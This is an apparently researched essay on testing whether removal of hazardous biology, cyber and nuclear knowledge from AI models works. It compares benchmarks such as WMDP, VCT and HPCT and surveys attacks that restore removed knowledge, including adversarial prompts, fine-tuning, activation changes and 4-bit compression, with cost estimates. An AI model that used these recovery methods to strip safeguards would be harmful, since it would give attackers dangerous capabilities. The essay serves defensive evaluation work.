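The numbers published in August 2025 are for a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from the agency's examples. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Using made-up prompts protected both the agency's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users.

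The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Even with no errors on 80 prompts, the true error rate could be nearly 4%. Real conversations about nuclear power or the news vastly outnumber attempts to build a weapon, so an error rate like that could produce far more false alarms than true ones. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second system that reviewed flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

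All of these percentages describe the classifier. They don't measure how much nuclear knowledge Claude has, so they can't serve as a baseline for testing whether that knowledge has been removed.

This kind of access also depends on politics. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. In May 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support work in classified environments, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced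 or removed. This is the right condition for measuring a model's knowledge, because refusals can't hide it. The announcement reports more than 40 completed evaluations but doesn't give their results.

CAISI can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. Its founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, so people with nuclear expertise can take part. Companies are also cooperating through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a common understanding of nuclear threats and evaluations, and Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Forum.

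### The dispute over publication

Supporters of public hazard tests can cite WMDP, which researchers have used widely. The unlearning papers use it, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses its biology questions to compare hazardous knowledge across models. Outsiders can also find faults in a public test. O'Brien and colleagues could discover the longest-answer trick only because they had the questions.

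Private tests don't get the scrutiny that public ones do. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the system card's strongest results. Some of the main results depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems and proprietary methods.

Publishing a hazard test is risky because the test can become a guide to misuse. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, acknowledges an "attention hazard", the risk that publication draws attention to dangerous possibilities. The paper omits the prompt for its task on evading screening and argues that the other tasks test abilities already described in public literature. It concludes that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks, partly because major AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models.

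Even if every fact in it is already public, a collection that experts have chosen and sorted by stage of attack could save a newcomer a lot of searching, though a single fact may add nothing for someone who already knows to look for it. This risk is hard to measure because a would-be attacker who learned something from a benchmark is unlikely to report it, while the benefits of publication show up in papers. Publication also can't be undone, which is a good reason to be stricter about biological questions than about most cyber ones.

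Public test questions also become less useful over time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that developers can optimise a model for the test without changing the underlying ability. A removal method could therefore remove the answers to the published questions but leave most of the other hazardous knowledge in the model.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows one compromise. It uses WMDP and another public test for basic knowledge, private tests for more sensitive skills in virology and molecular biology, and another set of private tests for work directly related to harmful agents. This seems better than making everything public or everything private, although outsiders can check only the least dangerous part. More detailed reporting on the private tests would help, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations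 openly.

Cryptography might eventually allow stronger checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that a particular private model had achieved a stated score on a specified test, without disclosing the model's weights or training data. SecureDNA already uses a related idea to check orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazards while keeping both the orders and the database secret. A zero-knowledge proof would stop a company from inventing a score, but it couldn't show that the test questions were good.

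## Checking that harmless questions stand in for hazardous knowledge

An evaluator who is reassured by a low score on a public hazard test assumes that a model that loses the published knowledge also loses the unpublished knowledge.

A larger model that has read more science will usually know more of both the harmless and the hazardous material, but this correlation isn't enough to show that one can stand in for the other, because unlearning targets particular texts and can break the link. The papers behind WMDP's public questions are in the forget set, so a method could erase what the model learned from them and leave what it learned from more dangerous papers. Evaluators can check this directly by removing the public knowledge and then testing the private knowledge.

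### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues ran this experiment once, using the 122 biology questions they had rejected as too sensitive as a private test. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT, and each time the private score was similar to the score on the public biology questions. The private scores appear only in a chart, but both models' public scores fell to about 30%, so the private scores must have fallen a long way too.

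Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The experiment does support them on the main point, since a fall of that size is far too large to be luck. It is weaker evidence that all the private knowledge went. With 122 questions, the 95% margin for a model that is only guessing is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 122) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

A model that can reliably answer a tenth of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score 32.5% on average, which is within that margin. That tenth is about twelve questions, all of which experts had judged too sensitive to publish.

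The two scores may also be similar for reasons other than shared knowledge. The private questions came from the same project and had the same four-option format, so any trick that works on the public questions probably works on the private ones too. And if the forget set included the papers behind the private questions, the experiment would show only that CUT can remove what it targets.

The check covered two models from 2023 and one hazard domain, biology. There was no equivalent check for chemistry or cybersecurity, so only expert judgement supports the proxy in those domains. Outsiders can't repeat the check or apply it to a new unlearning method because the questions are still private.

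### Right answers without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found two signs of a flaw in WMDP's biology questions. The first is that always picking the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. The second is that language models often chose the correct option when shown the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B did so 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 had probably not memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

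All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect only about 180 such questions from those scores, so the models were evidently using the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. They then compared a model trained on unfiltered text with two filtered models.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
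|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered, all flagged documents removed | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Filtered, with some flagged documents restored | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The 868 questions still contain some clues to their answers. The published totals imply that Llama 3.3 would get about 34% of them right from the answer choices alone, roughly what the filtered models scored when they also saw the questions. Llama 3.3 is about ten times their size and may be better at spotting clues, but much of the filtered models' remaining accuracy could also come from spotting them.

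Dropping these questions removed some tests of real knowledge along with the shortcuts. Filtering lowered the score on them by 17 to 24 points, which would not have happened if they had tested only exam technique. In many of them, each option is a complete claim about biology, so a model with knowledge of the subject can pick out the true one without seeing the question.

In the second test that O'Brien and colleagues made, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together. Each answer gets a score based on how probable the model finds it:

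score = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and each P is the probability the model gives a token based on all the text before it. Dividing by n keeps answers from scoring higher just because they have fewer tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those that include "all of the above".

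This format prevents a model from comparing the options, but the model may still prefer a false answer in familiar wording to a true one in unusual wording. A model that scores at chance may therefore still know the answers.

The choice of test can change how effective a removal appears. The filtered model in the last row of the table lost 42% of its above-chance score on the full set and 51% on the 868 questions. On the 1,076 questions, it scored no higher than chance.

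Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing biology quizzes from the training text, leaving the models less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword search flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap.

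Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that the score measures knowledge. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the result. The false papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text in the style of biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. If so, a rise of a few points after an attack may not mean that the attack restored any knowledge.

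### Blank and incoherent answers

The standard WMDP setup forces a choice by comparing the probabilities of four letters. If evaluators instead let the model write its own answer, an unlearned model may write something that isn't one of the options. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that this can make a removal look much better than it is. After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr scored 18.5% on WMDP biology, well below chance, but on the questions where it chose an option, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly better than the original model.

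These figures imply that the model answered only about 27% of the questions. Those may have been the easiest ones for it, so 68.9% probably overstates its remaining knowledge overall. But a score far below 25% should make an evaluator suspicious, since a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject would still get a quarter right by guessing.

Forced choice hides the opposite problem, in which a model picks the right letter for no good reason. A researcher posting on an online forum examined this in unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. Changing the internal activations of a version unlearned with RMU raised its biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, apparently recovering much of the lost knowledge. But when the model wrote out its answers to questions where its choice had changed, the researcher judged only 40% of them genuine, meaning that the reasoning supported the correct option. For a second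 version, unlearned with a variant of RMU, the figure was 47%. The other answers contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or did not support it.

Unlearning had damaged how these models wrote in general, so the 40% and 47% are best compared with results on questions that the models had answered correctly all along. The researcher judged 63% and 60% of those answers genuine. The recovered answers were therefore worse than the models' usual standard, but many were still genuine. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that evaluators should read some of a model's written answers before concluding that an attack has restored knowledge.

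### When removal spreads too far

CUT lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU virology from 52.4% to 22.9%. This was a drawback of the removal, but it is also indirect evidence that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous knowledge. CUT's forget set consisted of specialised research papers, yet the removal also affected introductory virology. If it affected knowledge that ordinary, it probably affected the more dangerous knowledge as well.

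A more precise unlearning method would spare ordinary virology, but it might also spare the unpublished knowledge that WMDP is supposed to represent. The result on the 122 questions comes from an imprecise method, so it doesn't show that a more precise one would remove that knowledge.

Removing hazardous knowledge more precisely has also been hard. Li and colleagues collected a retain set of general biology papers that might have protected the neighbouring knowledge, but they used encyclopedia articles instead and released the papers for others to try. CUT performed better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, because similar text could reteach the model what it was meant to lose.

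Some tests can't detect this kind of damage. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of retained biology because those exam subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. This is reasonable, since a fall in those subjects might be partly intended, but a model that had lost all of introductory virology could then appear undamaged. Reporting the virology score separately would let readers decide how much of the loss is acceptable.

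### Harder tests of biological knowledge

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice test can't distinguish memorisation from understanding. They think memorised facts may be especially common in their biology section, because many questions came from open-access papers that models had probably been trained on. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, and suggest that open-ended conversational tests may suit future models better.

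SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk and employed several of WMDP's authors, has since built harder tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is about working out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Its original version has 322 questions, many with images. It covers methods that could be misused but excludes openly hazardous material, so it is also a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

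The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model company Reflection, uses a format in which each VCT question has four to ten statements. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones, and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP, so a removal has much more room to lower the score.

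Two related tests use the same format. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts chose because of their potential for misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology, the open-answer test that OpenAI has also used, now has 96 questions. Graders mark each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

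*Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 open-weight models, including Reflection's own model, Beam.

| Test | Questions used | Human comparison | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, questions without images | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

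For VCT, the human figure is the experts' actual score. For HPCT and MBCT, it is a score that beats the median expert, and for World-Class Biology, it is one that beats the experts' average. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on HPCT, so anyone can download a model that does better than most experts on questions about these pathogens.

Commercial models score at least as well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives scores of about 54% on VCT, 60% on MBCT and 68% on World-Class Biology for a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. On each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, the model scored higher than every human expert who had taken that test. These tests don't attempt to measure whether the model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

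The results also show how far scores on two biology tests can diverge. Kimi K3, the best model on MBCT, beat Beam by nearly 11 points on that test but trailed it by one point on HPCT. Because the tests have only 100 or 200 questions, some of that difference may be chance. Still, someone who used routine laboratory knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous pathogens would have ranked these two models wrongly.

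Access to the questions is limited. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes VCT as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Reflection's results show that at least one outside developer can use the other three tests as well. SecureBio publishes all its results on a public dashboard, so anyone can follow how models improve. But readers without access to the questions can't check them for shortcuts the way O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP.

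### Using the harder tests to measure removal

SecureBio's reports and Reflection's report measure what models can do, but none of them compares a model before and after removal. Beam went through data filtering, but the filters Reflection describes dealt with personal data and sexual content, so Beam's biology scores don't show whether filtering hazardous documents works. Reflection says future filtering will target individual harms, and Beam's scores could then serve as a baseline for a later model.

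These tests would suit strong models better than the small ones that most removal research uses. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached about 50% on WMDP biology. A model like that might score close to zero on VCT before any removal, so its score could hardly fall. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises most public biology tests because models now come close to full marks. That makes the tests poor at tracking progress, but it is less of a problem for measuring removal because high scores have plenty of room to fall.

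All-or-nothing marking can exaggerate how much knowledge unlearning removes. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If unlearning lowers the accuracy on each statement to 80%, the score falls by about half, to 26% (0.8⁶). Reporting the accuracy on single statements as well would make the smaller drop clear.

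Refusals are a greater danger, because on these tests a refusal can look like ignorance. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio noted that the earlier GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of HPCT questions and Claude Opus 4 over 90%. SecureBio therefore also scores models on only the questions they answer. Reflection doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers on VCT, HPCT or MBCT. Having experts question the model doesn't solve the problem either. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and refusals made it difficult to establish how much the model knew about virology.

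An evaluator testing removal should therefore use a version of the model without refusal training, as SecureBio did for part of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-answer tests also need reliable graders. On World-Class Biology, Reflection used a majority vote of three language models, all of which were among the 13 models being tested. The experts' marking criteria limit how much this could distort the results, but independent graders would be better.

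Tasks for AI agents are closer to practical work but less suited to measuring what knowledge is stored in a model. In one ABC-Bench task, agents design DNA fragments using software, and Beam solved each of the ten problems in at least one of three attempts. An agent with such tools or web search might succeed without the stored knowledge, so its success wouldn't show that the removal had failed.

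SecureBio also has a test, BioTIER, which it intends to guide both what developers leave out of pretraining data and what models refuse. Experts divided its 542 prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The results published so far concern refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The same division could help evaluators check whether removing hazardous knowledge also removed useful biology, provided that they marked the answers for accuracy.

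An evaluator could learn more than WMDP and MMLU allow by giving the three existing tests in VCT's format to the same model before and after removal. A successful removal would lower the HPCT score sharply and leave the MBCT score almost unchanged, while the change in the VCT score would show how much of the virology in between was lost. Because the tests share a format, differences in how far the scores fell would be hard to attribute to exam technique. HPCT has only 100 questions, so the experiment could detect a large loss of knowledge but not a small amount that remained.

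## Choosing the attacks a removal must withstand

A quiz score measures what a model knows as its developer left it. An adversary can try to recover the removed knowledge, and their chances depend on their access to the model, the computing power they can afford and the text they can train it on. A removal that holds against one adversary may fail immediately against another, so evaluators have to decide which adversaries they are testing against before they choose attacks.

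### What the adversary has

People who use a model through a website can change only what they type. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own text, without giving them the weights. Li and colleagues point out that the company can then run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, or stolen a closed one, can fine-tune and use it without that step.

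| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | Rewords the request or adds text to it, by hand or by automated search | Prompts, though many automated searches need the weights |
| Supplied facts | Puts a passage containing the missing information in the prompt | Prompts |
| Activation changes | Alters the model's internal activations while it runs | Weights |
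| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on related or unrelated text | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely, often just to save memory | Weights |

Tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations, can be informative about closed models too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the evaluators had held out. A company that sells only access to its model could therefore fine-tune the model itself to get some warning about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

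Researchers usually give an attack's budget in training steps. In each step, the software processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights once. Batches differ in size, so a thousand steps in one paper can involve many times as much text as a thousand in another. The number of tokens is a better guide, and together with the model's size it gives a rough figure for the computing:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

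The meaning of a successful attack depends on the attacker's training data. If the data contain the answers, the model may simply learn them, as almost any model would, so the attack measures how hard it is to put the knowledge back. If the model starts giving answers that the data don't contain, it must have had the knowledge all along, and the removal only hid it.

### WMDP's own tests

Li and colleagues tested CUT against an automated attack called GCG, which keeps adjusting a string of text added to the prompt until the model complies. They took one biology question and one cyber question, reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and attacked the model before and after unlearning. The attack succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100 data-centre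 chip.

Li and colleagues describe this as a qualitative experiment, and two prompts are too few to support a much stronger claim. An attack that worked on half of all prompts would fail on both of these a quarter of the time. The two step counts also measure different things, because the attack only had to overcome a refusal in the original model, but had to recover knowledge from an unlearned model that could no longer write a coherent sentence on the subject.

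Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that CUT does more than mask the information.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text until its training loss stopped falling, and its WMDP cyber score recovered. The paper is inconsistent about which text they used. The description of the experiment refers to the retain set (general programming material), but the chart caption refers to the forget set (text about hacking). The knowledge had probably survived in the model if they used the retain set, whereas the model may have relearned some of it if they used the forget set. Either way, they conclude that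 CUT doesn't protect open-weight models.

The three tests were not all run on the same model, so the comparison isn't exact. But a method that had withstood seven hours of automated prompting and a search of the model's activations failed against ordinary training, which is a good reason not to infer resistance to one type of attack from resistance to another.

### The attacks in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much broader set of attacks. They trained all their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with the same architecture, so the unfiltered model shows roughly what the filtered ones would have known without filtering. For comparison, they applied two post-training defences, circuit breaking alone and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations during training to teach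 it to withstand such disturbances. They left out TAR because of the computation it requires and earlier reports of its weaknesses.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology forget set of 24,453 documents. It went through the set twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The attack was run four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

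| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Automated adversarial prompt | Better protection on average | Some protection |
| Activation changes | Weak on multiple choice, strong when the model saw each answer separately | Comparable overall |
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | No knowledge regained | Failed quickly |
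| Fine-tuning on the biology forget set | Most resistant | Failed much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer then supplied | Failed | Failed |

The encyclopedia result is the clearest evidence that circuit breaking leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning it. General encyclopedia articles teach a model almost nothing about specialised virology, so a model that regains this knowledge after fine-tuning on them must still have had it. The filtered models regained nothing, as we would expect if they had never had the knowledge. This attack is also the easiest to carry out, because it requires no hazardous text. A business that fine-tuned the model on its own documents might undo circuit breaking by accident.

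The activation attack is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues tuned each change to the activations on 32 questions, then tested it on others. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model scored each answer separately, and they suspect that it had taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, reports a similar problem with soft token attacks, in which the attacker replaces words in the prompt with freely adjustable numbers. Such attacks can't reliably audit unlearning, because an attack with that much freedom may succeed through what the attacker put in.

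To test whether models could use facts supplied to them, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models could use the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often couldn't. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore made up for a weakness in each method, and also improved resistance to worked examples and activation changes.

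Every defence failed when the attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provided the information that filtering had left out. Two layers of defence give less protection than they seem to if the attacker can remove one before attacking the other.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the fine-tuning result. They attacked the released models and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or even reverse. Their attacks lasted only 293 steps, with three runs per condition, so they don't establish what would happen over 10,000 steps. But the results suggest that part of the measured resistance may depend on how the attacker sets up the training.

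### Whether hazardous text is the main obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the computing power, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these attacks would cost about $50, for ten hours on an H200 GPU at $5 an hour. They also read the result less favourably, as showing that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance.

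So O'Brien and colleagues argue instead that the attacker's main obstacle may be getting high-quality text for the attack. WMDP's questions and texts together cost over $200,000, and from this they infer that a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. A set of truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble, because fewer people know enough to do it. They acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the attack's success.

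This argument is plausible for know-how that specialists rarely write down, but filtering can't remove that knowledge, since it was never in the training collection. Filtering removes text that a developer had already collected, mostly from the public internet. The forget set in the main attack consists of papers indexed in PubMed. The $200,000 is also a poor guide to the price of the text alone, because it includes paying experts to write and check thousands of questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

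Sorting the useful documents from the rest takes knowledge, and a novice might do it badly. The argument would be much stronger if someone had repeated the attack with text that a non-expert had gathered in a few days. It would support O'Brien and colleagues if that attack worked poorly, but if it worked well, the need to sort documents would be a very small obstacle.

### Recovery for about $80 in protein models

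Viral proteins removed from training data are easy to get, because the public labels that help a developer filter them out also help an attacker find them. In a study published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of the ESM-2 design with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral families until each performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

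Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The table shows the computing needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences, for the group of viruses that required the most. An exaFLOP is a billion billion operations. All costs assume $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Parameters | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
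| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The group in the table consists of unclassified viruses and phages, which infect bacteria. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on pathogens of concern recovered with less than half as much computing as performance on that group, and performance on influenza A had recovered by the first check. The $80 figure therefore probably overstates the cost of recovering performance on the viruses that a developer would most want the removal to cover.

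At 650 million parameters, recovery made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse, by less than a tenth of the amount that viral predictions improved. That loss would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed well ahead, so the training probably improved performance on the task in general and recovered little of what filtering had removed.

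### From proteins to language

The protein result is a general warning for language models that filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from learning the missing material later. Work on genome models supports this. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Black and colleagues partly restored the abilities that filtering had taken from Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so we can't tell how complete that recovery was. Scale AI describes a second study in which researchers used common techniques to recover harmful knowledge from genome models.

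The price carries over to chat models much less well. A protein model learns patterns in sequences, whereas a chat model has to learn facts and put them into words. Maiwald and colleagues tested only the ESM-2 design, with one training run per model. They left out the cost of finding data, and they consider that omission reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other subjects. They also measured prediction, and nobody has worked out how better prediction translates into an ability to cause harm.

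Filtering may have appeared to fail in proteins and succeed in language only because the language models faced a smaller attack. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on the language models used about 12.6 exaFLOPs by the formula above, slightly less than the smallest amount that could have restored the largest protein model. By the same formula, that protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, at least two and a half times as many as the language models received. A somewhat longer attack with more text might also have restored the filtered language models, but nobody has published one, so the point at which they would fully recover is unknown.

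### Relearning from harmless public text

An attacker may not need hazardous text to attack an unlearned model. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the full forget set. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cyber material, then fine-tuned the models on general paragraphs based on public articles. Before fine-tuning, they checked that these paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. To test the models, they removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had another language model grade the written answers on a ten-point scale.

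After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, the average grade was 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. In a separate comparison on Zephyr-7B, the original model scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered that to between 1.00 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20, recovering about five-sixths of the loss in each case. These grades mainly reflect how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent but wrong answer could still score well. They are therefore weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than a marked exam would be.

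An experiment on harmless knowledge in the same paper is more convincing. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again gave her name when asked about her. It can't have learned the name from the excerpts, so the unlearning had hidden the name without removing it.

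Relearning didn't always work. In this experiment and another on invented authors, recovery was harder the longer the researchers had run the unlearning. On the invented authors, the success rate also fell after about 40 steps of relearning. An evaluator who tries only one length of relearning and sees no recovery may have stopped too early or trained for too long.

### Compression to 4 bits

People often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, usually by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that such rounding could recover up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. An ordinary user trying to save memory could therefore restore the knowledge without intending to.

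Sadhu and colleagues found in May 2026 that compression undoes some removal methods much more than others. In the most worrying case, a method had lowered Qwen-3-8B's cyber score from 53.7% to 33.3% while leaving its general ability almost intact. Compression raised the score by 11 points, more than half of what the model had lost. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent had cut the biology score to 26.0%, and compression raised it only to 31.0%, but that model was already useless, with an MMLU score below chance. The recoveries given in the paper's text for methods of this kind are somewhat larger than those in its results table.

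Other methods survived compression either because they had hardly changed the model or because they had wrecked it. The first group had lowered hazard scores by an average of only 1.6 points, so there was little to recover. Sadhu and colleagues' own method did better, and its biology score on Llama fell a little further after compression, from 43.0% to 39.0%. Passing this test has some value because compression is so common, but fine-tuning can change weights far more than rounding does.

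### Cost as a measure of robustness

Since an attacker with the weights and enough suitable text can probably train the knowledge back in, it makes more sense to ask how much a successful attack costs than whether one exists. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measure this directly, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They count how many tokens of medical papers a model has to train on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. For models of about one billion parameters, the counts were:

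- 0.10 million tokens after filtering
- 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning with RMU
- 2.09 million with DETER, which filters the data and also regularly pushes the model away from predicting medical text during its first training

With DETER, the attack was twenty times as long as with filtering alone, but at the prices in the protein study it would still cost about four cents in computing. Both defences can be trivial to undo even when the ratio between them is large, so evaluators should report the absolute cost of the attack as well as the ratio.

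The figure also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed about 3,000 times fewer tokens than O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. But these models were smaller, and predicting medical papers is easier than answering hard questions about them, because a model can partly succeed by learning their vocabulary and style.

It is unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. For models protected only by data filtering, Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed to restore the knowledge fell slightly as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. Even if the number stays the same, a larger model costs more to train on each token. Repeating O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would take about 1,800 exaFLOPs. At the same prices, that would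 come to roughly $6,000, enough to deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

Computing is only part of the bill. A fuller estimate would be:

total cost = (cost of one run × number of runs) + cost of data + cost of skilled work

Published estimates of an attack's cost usually cover one successful run. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, give the attacker the best training settings for each model, which a real attacker would have to find by trial and error. Lack of skill may be a larger obstacle than money for many people. GovAI notes that restoring filtered abilities has historically taken time and skill, and coding agents are likely to reduce the need for both. Any estimate of an attack's cost or difficulty therefore needs a date, and developers can't assume that an attack too difficult for most people at a model's release will stay that way.

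Some tests are too small to show how much effort an attack would take. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 100 steps of relearning, on a model whose WMDP cyber score had fallen by about one point, from 49.3% to 48.2%, so there was almost nothing to recover. The paper recommends longer tests. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks, defences and scoring in one toolkit to make such results easier to compare.

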